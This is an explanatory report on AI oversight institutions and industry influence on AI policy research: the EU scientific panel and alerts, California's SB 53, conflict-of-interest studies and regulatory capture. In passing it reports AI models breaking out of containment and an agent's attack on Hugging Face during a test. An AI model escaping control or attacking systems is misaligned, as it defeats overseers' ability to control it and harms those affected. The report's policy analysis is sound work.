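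It is uncertain whether the Commission will use its strongest powers. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks is far too few. He and three other lawmakers also argue that the rules do not cover research and testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This disagreement bears on the most serious case so far, the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

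### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model.

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example because its developer used enough computing power to train it. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to identify the developer and set out the facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

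The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model itself or ask the developer to take measures. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which triggers the extra duties. The panel cannot order any of these steps. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that alerts can lead to investigations.

Before it decides, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of its members agree, which means 20 people on a full panel. The AI Office can refuse, so unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the panel has no right to see the information.

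#### Who sits on it

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, for renewable terms of two years. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission, and they serve in a personal capacity. At least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, and no country can have more than three members. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as chair.

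Four of the code's thirteen authors are on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung. They know what the clauses were supposed to achieve, which should help the AI Office interpret them. They may also find it harder to conclude that a clause they wrote does not work.

The panel also includes people who test models for the companies. Hjalmar Wijk helped run METR's inquiry at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which signed an evaluation agreement with OpenAI in November. Excluding everyone with such experience would leave the panel with little practical knowledge of frontier models. The rules bar conflicts of interest with developers and require members to publish their interests. A sensible minimum would be for members to step aside when the panel considers a company their employer is evaluating.

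#### No alert so far

The Commission had announced no qualified alert by 25 November 2026. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to use these alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained full investigative powers. But it appointed the panel that sends them only two months before that year ended, so nobody could send an alert for most of the year.

The alert matters less now that the Commission can question companies without it. It would still put on record a specific concern shared by a majority of named experts. If the public learned of the alert and the AI Office did nothing in response, the office would be expected to explain why.

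The panel has had an effect through less formal means. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping human control. It then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Virkkunen said that Brussels had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

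The Commission credits the panel in writing for this change, which was to a regulator's questions rather than to a product. However, in the last question the Commission asks the companies to state what they altered, which is the information outsiders lacked about the AISI test of Astra. The answers would be even more useful if the Commission published part of them.

Panel members can also comment in public. Maarten Herbosch, a Belgian member, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but might not cover future incidents. Such advice could lead to a better reporting rule, though only lawmakers can amend the Act.

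### California's expert report and SB 53

California convened an expert panel before it passed a law on the largest AI models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of those models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and undergo outside audits. He asked three people to help the state find another approach: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had also founded an AI company; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former judge on the state's supreme court.

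The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared on 17 June 2025. It argued for evidence-based policy and, where evidence was missing, for rules that would produce more. It neither supported nor opposed any particular bill.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a narrower bill in progress, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and announced that he had based the expansion on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

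| What the report favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety, security and testing before release | Enacted; the fullest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations |
| Public information on how developers obtain training data | Not enacted in SB 53 |
| Public information on effects after release | No general duty |
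| Reports of harmful incidents | Enacted for critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Enacted, mainly for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers must disclose the part outside evaluators played; no safe harbour |
| Thresholds that use more than computing power | Partly enacted, by adding revenue |

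The bill's author credited the report for the transparency and incident rules, but the whistleblower protections were in the bill before the report existed. Newsom's veto also influenced the whole package. It gave legislators a rough idea of how far he would go, and a bill that relied on disclosure had a better chance of being signed than one that relied on liability.

Outside evaluation fared worst. The bill at one stage required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Illinois later enacted its own audit requirement. In California, a large developer can comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator, whereas a signatory of the EU code needs an accepted reason not to use one. Disclosure still lets customers and journalists compare companies, but a company that expects nobody to care has little reason to change.

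Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so the risk of a public case brought by the attorney general is probably the stronger deterrent. Within months, the law had visibly affected company documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. There is less evidence that it has affected releases.

### The International AI Safety Report

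The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed to it, but they made no policy recommendations.

Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore support the same report. But because it makes no proposals, its influence is harder to trace than that of California's report, whose proposals can be checked against later laws. A minister could read the report, change their mind about a bill and leave no record of the reason.

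The California group drew on the report's classification of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. In 2025, researchers at a conference backed by Singapore's government built on the report when they agreed on priorities for safety research. These examples show that people who advise governments use the report as a reference, but not that any government changed a rule because of it. They are also too few to support a general claim about its influence.

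The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body set up by the UN General Assembly, covers some of the same topics. It has 40 experts, with Bengio as co-chair, and published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, about two months after the attack. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control. The panel also reviewed methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

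Bengio has led the international report, co-chaired the UN panel, chaired a working group on the EU code and joined the EU's scientific panel. Other researchers have also held several such roles. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, was a vice-chair for the EU code and helped write the California report. This overlap is one way ideas spread between documents that barely cite each other, but it also means that a government consulting four panels may get fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

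### When the final text is weaker

Academics on expert panels can also fail to persuade the other members. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the group's few specialists in ethics. He worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

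In April 2019, Metzinger wrote in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, had asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable". He said industry members then pressed to remove the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger accused the Commission of "ethics washing", although he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

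This is one participant's account of private meetings. The published text confirms the outcome but not who pressed for it, and some members may have had non-commercial reasons, such as doubt that prohibitions belonged in ethics guidelines. Two months later, the same group did recommend a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The Act excludes military uses, so his other main example never became a red line in EU law on AI.

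China's final rules on generative AI were weaker than the draft in a way that some academics wanted. The draft, which the country's internet regulator published in April 2023, would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of training data. Chinese legal scholars and companies objected that nobody could guarantee this. The final rules, published that July, instead required providers to take effective measures to improve data quality. They also exempted systems not offered to the public and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content.

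The timing suggests that the scholars' criticism could have influenced the change, but there were other possible causes. Companies wanted the same things, and the final rules came from seven government bodies, some of them responsible for promoting industry and science. A particular clause therefore can't safely be attributed to any individual scholar.

### What academics add to public comments

Most academics never join a panel, but in the United States anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule. The agency publishes a draft, invites written comments and must consider them before issuing the final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence people offer in comments about AI.

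The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They included only cases in which the agency later produced a response, such as a report or guidance. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct when checked against documents the researchers had marked by hand.

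The statistical models accounted for comment length and for some organisations commenting often. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Nearly all of the difference came from research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often. Universities did not cite significantly more legal or government sources than businesses did, but civil society groups cited more sources of every type.

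Businesses mostly cited websites in their public comments, which is evidence against a common worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely more on their status and experience, which fits poorly with their calls for evidence-based policy.

In an exploratory part of the study, 40% of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Some of that gap probably arises because records of authors' employers are more complete for research articles than for websites. In the main analysis, no type of commenter was reliably more likely than another to cite itself after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Just 38 of the 779 commenters, including nine universities, accounted for 55% of self-citation.

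The claim in the paper's discussion that businesses cite their own research most often does not match these figures. When businesses cited themselves, 64% of the works had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Across all commenters, preprints made up 42% of the research cited. Regulators who waited for peer review would miss a good deal of research in a field that changes this fast, but to use preprints they would have to judge the quality of the work without much help.

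The researchers left out supplementary attachments, including research papers and reports, which may affect the comparison with companies. A company that attached a technical report instead of citing it would seem to have offered very little evidence. The study also did not record what each comment asked for, so a long list of references could support either a balanced review or a one-sided case.

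It also could not measure influence, since many of the 40 proposals have not led to a regulation. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that better evidence makes a comment more influential. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, partly to help the rule survive a challenge in court. An academic whose comment is cited in the published explanation of a rule therefore knows that somebody read it, but has to compare the draft with the final rule to see whether it made any difference.

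## What funding and career ties do to independence

In comments on AI rules, universities cite far more research than businesses do, but companies help pay for and write some of that research. Companies also support some of the people who advise on or test products. Axon paid the members of its ethics board, for example, and METR used OpenAI's models free of charge for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

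A tie like this is not evidence that anyone changed a finding or a piece of advice. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) defines a person as having a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have another interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. A person can meet this definition and still judge well. Demonstrating an effect requires showing that researchers would have found or advised something different without the tie, which is much harder than counting ties.

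### How a tie could change behaviour

Several ties can affect the same career. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, points out that large technology companies give grants, hold data that some studies need, and hire many PhD graduates. They also sponsor the conferences where computer scientists publish, and their employees help select the papers. A researcher who annoys one of these companies has a lot to lose, even if the company never makes a threat.

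| Tie | Behaviour it could change | Evidence that would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Which questions a lab studies | Topics before and after a grant, set against those of applicants who narrowly missed one |
| Computing power | Preference for projects that need large models | What a lab works on after its free computing runs out |
| Model access | Choice of tests, wording of criticism | Drafts from before and after company review; a record of who lost access |
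| Consultancies | Advice to governments | Positions on the same rule before and after the contract |
| Shares | Support for rules that would lower a company's value | Advice from shareholders and others who saw the same evidence |
| Job prospects | Willingness to criticise a likely employer | Earlier papers by people who joined a company, set against those of similar people who didn't |
| Status | Agreement with those who offer invitations and board seats | How often critics and supporters of similar standing receive them |

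Companies and universities keep many of the necessary records private, including rejected grant applications and early drafts.

A company can also influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 researchers study whether chatbots make users dependent. Ten expect serious harm and ten expect little. A company funds only those who expect little harm, and with the extra staff they publish three papers each, while the others publish one each. The field now has 30 papers from researchers who expected little harm and ten from those who expected serious harm. All 20 may have reported their results honestly, and a comparison of each researcher's views before and after the funding would find no change. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought companies did choose people this way, supporting those whose sincere commitments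 "happen to line up with theirs".

### Faculty ties at four universities

The best-known count of academic ties is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* by Abdalla and Abdalla (2021). They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149 professors, 77 of whom (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted company funding for graduate study and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie.

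The 84% is a rough figure because more than 100 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The share of the whole group with a tie could be anywhere from 47%, if none of them had one, to 91%, if all of them did. For grants and awards alone, the range is 29% to 73%. The wider measure also counts an old internship the same as a current contract, and the four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field.

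Among professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received company money, the same share as for everyone working on AI. The figures therefore give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. But company ties were common in the articles that policymakers are most likely to read. Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 commentaries on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, and ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

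### Researchers who move to companies

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) follows careers from 2000 to 2020 using the affiliations printed on papers. Of the 60,701 AI researchers observed for at least five years, 4,751 (8%) started in academia and later published mainly from a company.

Researchers who moved from academia to industry had about three times as many citations on average as those who stayed, and researchers in deep learning, the method behind today's language models, were more likely to move. A quarter of researchers' moves from the five top-ranked universities to new institutions were to companies. Fewer people moved from companies to universities. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched the researchers who moved to industry with similar academics who had stayed, and found that moving raised a researcher's citations at first but the gain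 faded with time in industry.

These figures are out of date because they end before ChatGPT's release. The method also misses anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing, which is a growing problem as frontier labs disclose less about their models.

The prospect of a company job could affect people who never take one. A professor may avoid a project that would embarrass a frontier lab because their students hope to work there. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru lost her job as a leader of Google's AI ethics research after a dispute with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. She was an employee, so her case is limited evidence about outside researchers, but it gave academics considering a company job a reason to think about what they would be free to publish.

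### Newer counts, and ties that papers leave out

Company involvement has grown since then, at least in research on language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals. From 2002 to 2018, fewer than a quarter of each year's papers had an author who worked for a company. The share reached 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of all the papers had only company authors, so most of the growth probably came from joint work.

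Readers can see these ties because the company's name is on the paper. Grants, consultancies and shares are easier to miss. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden ties in a field that, like AI safety, depends on companies for data. For 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, they searched public records for links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted only funding, employment and joint work within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

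Such a tie existed for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed one in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Some authors may not have realised that they should mention the tie, since the most common kind was earlier joint work with company staff, which is less obviously a conflict than money.

Most of the 1,210 authors had no tie. The top tenth accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or joint work with each company. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so a government looking for a prominent expert without one would have few to choose from.

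Bak-Coleman and colleagues also checked editors and reviewers for company ties. About a third of the 80 academic editors had recent ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. None of the published papers disclosed these ties. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, the researchers estimate that four in five papers had a company tie at some stage. This assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, which may not be true. On the other hand, the researchers probably missed many ties among authors. When they compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding.

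### Evidence of an effect

The social media study comes closest to detecting an effect when it compares topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines, and rare in research on platform dynamics. A company would have reason to prefer research that attributes problems to users' choices rather than to its product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who already had those interests, and they did not compare findings within a topic.

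Researchers in other fields have made that comparison. In nutrition science, according to a review that Bosten and Kleinberg cite, studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry money. AI safety papers are harder to sort into favourable and unfavourable than studies of a food or drug, and it isn't always obvious what a frontier lab would want a paper to find. A lab may dislike a study of its model's faults but welcome one that makes the model look powerful, or one that supports rules its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

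The strongest evidence of intent in any industry came from tobacco companies' internal documents, which lawsuits made public in the 1990s. The companies financed a research council with a board of distinguished scientists, but lawyers often decided what it would fund. The lawyers sought research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Much of the research was good science, and the companies cited it in court as proof that they had acted responsibly.

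Abdalla and Abdalla use the tobacco industry's history to suggest what to look for in technology companies, without claiming that the companies are doing the same thing. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". We know that ties to frontier labs are common and often undisclosed, but nothing comparable to the tobacco files is public for these labs, so we don't know how much the ties have changed what outside researchers find about AI safety.

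### Regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues asked how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write is not capture if it serves the public interest.

In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

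| Route of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Control of information about models | 9 |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Experts mentioned academia more often than any other intermediary. They pointed to funding for university labs, dependence on company computing power, and advisory seats and professorships for researchers whose views suit a company. One recalled asking a small circle of people at an AI ethics conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a connection with DeepMind, and a large share had.

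Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. The majority worried that company influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The counts reflect what a small group considered important after seeing a list, so they don't measure how well any of these methods work.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about major international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most frequent types included efforts to shape public debate and disputed or unlawful practices in areas such as privacy and copyright. The researchers conclude that the public should treat the problem as an emergency.

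News coverage can supply examples of influence but is a poor basis for estimating how often it succeeds, because reporters have little reason to write about a meeting that changed nothing. The public interest is also hard to define. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Even the removal of "red lines" from the EU's ethics guidelines, as Thomas Metzinger describes it, is a case of capture only if it harmed the public.

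### The dispute over a policy paper

In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt rules that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need, because companies hold much of it and may not release it until a law requires them to.

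Casper and colleagues also charged that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). New AI rules could affect all these companies.

In October 2024 the article gained an authors' note saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the piece gave only their personal views. They do not appear to have answered the later charge in public. The note confirms the main fact but doesn't name the authors concerned or the companies they work with, so the criticism is fair on disclosure. A legislator deciding how much evidence to demand before regulating Meta would want to know that one of the authors held a senior post there.

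Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden", since they offer no evidence that anyone meant to conceal them, and some of the roles were well known in the field. They also don't show that the ties affected the argument. By their own count, 12 authors with no undisclosed company role signed the same text, which also recommended incident reporting and an investigation of transparency requirements. They are a little careless with their own evidence, too. A caption in their paper states that a large majority of academic computer scientists have received money from or worked for large technology companies, but the figures behind it cover only four universities and leave out professors whose funding was unknown.

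All five researchers co-wrote a follow-up article with 15 others, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., *Science*, 2025). According to its summary line, policy should also help generate evidence as well as draw on it, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. The two sides may therefore disagree more about disclosure than about policy.

### Research by a company's permission

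After a political consultancy misused the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress in 2018 that independent academics would study social media and elections, and that Facebook would have no control over what they published. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with the company's researchers on a series of studies. In one, they tested what happened when people deactivated their Facebook or Instagram accounts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites the results, which were published in 2024.

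Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, called his 2023 *Science* article about it "Independence by permission". Even if academics are free to report whatever they find, they need the company's permission to study its platform, and the company decides whether there will be another study.

David Lazer, one of the experiment's 32 authors, had led a 2009 paper warning that a privileged group of academics could end up publishing work from private data that nobody else could criticise or replicate. His participation doesn't necessarily contradict that warning. If only the company can make such an experiment possible, a researcher who refuses to work with it protects their independence but leaves the question to the company's own staff.

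Outside testers of frontier models are in much the same position, since even those free to publish depend on the company to invite them back.

### The case for close ties

Even critics of company influence accept part of the case for working with companies. Abdalla and Abdalla write that critical research on these systems is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to them. Kirkham credits companies with resources, training for students and studies that nobody else could do. The social media papers with company ties had about twice the impact of the others, measured by citations and public attention. Better data may be one reason, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of publicity or the researchers' fame.

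Policymakers also need people who know how companies build and test their systems. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who specialised in cybercrime. The former officials gave lawmakers both helpful information and points that suited the company. Excluding them would have deprived lawmakers of the helpful information, which a well-informed committee could separate from the rest.

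Trust is harder to measure. The fixes that followed AISI's regular meetings with OpenAI suggest that it helps when testers and engineers speak openly, but familiarity can also make testers more lenient.

This is a good case for access but a much weaker one for the other ties. A tester can't examine an unreleased model without the company's help, but they learn nothing about the model from owning the company's shares. Consulting fees are in between, because the researcher may learn something from the work, but the payment gives them a reason to keep the client happy. It would make sense to accept the ties that provide information and remove as many of the others as possible. Anthropic, for example, says that its embedded evaluators should hold no shares in the company.

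### Which remedies have been tested

**Disclosure** has the most evidence, and that evidence is discouraging. The journals in the social media study had disclosure rules, but fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them, and the rate did not clearly improve over time. Editors could check declarations against public lists of grants, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did, and authors without ties could state explicitly that they have no funding from, joint work with or employment at a relevant company. According to Bosten and Kleinberg, the main language-processing association did not require a conflict statement at all, so its conferences could start with an even simpler step, a form at submission.

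Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, so Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting most financial relationships between companies and researchers. This would suit a field in which researchers can get their materials from other sources. In AI safety, it would also end much of the testing of unreleased models, unless a law guaranteed access to them.

**Recusal** is useful when there is a particular decision to step away from, as with Paul Christiano's promise to stay out of CAISI's work on OpenAI. But it depends on people following the rule, and some don't. Journals expect editors to hand over papers by their recent co-authors, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with company ties were by such co-authors. They found none among the papers handled by editors without ties. Recusal also does little to limit a person's general influence on which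 risks a field takes seriously.

**Pooled funding** separates a researcher from any single company, provided the companies do not choose the projects. The tobacco council had a scientific board and money from several companies, but it still served its funders because their lawyers controlled which projects were chosen. Kirkham suggests that companies fund organisations rather than named individuals, and that the reviewers have no link to the company and don't know who the applicants are. He also suggests that universities stop topping up company grants and move money towards subjects that companies neglect. These proposals are sensible, but he cites no trial of them. Foundation money is not neutral either, as the dispute over Horizon's congressional fellows showed.

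**Waiting periods** would stop people from moving straight between an official post and a company. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger limits on jobs after government service, along with better pay and working conditions for regulators, though they did not test either idea in their interviews. But stricter limits could make hiring harder, since Energy Department officials say existing restrictions already put some candidates off. A long wait would be especially hard on a young researcher with a temporary post and no university job to return to.

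The right to publish has been tested in practice a few times. In METR's work at Anthropic, it protected METR's freedom to disagree with the company better than it protected readers' ability to check the evidence.

Kirkham would go further and have an independent body choose qualified researchers on merit. Companies would have to give them access, with trade secrets protected. The EU's code of practice is a small step towards this, although companies still select the evaluators. Until access is fair, Kirkham wants conferences and journals to reject papers that rely on privileged access to a company's data. That would put pressure on companies, but it would also have blocked publication of the 2020 election experiment.
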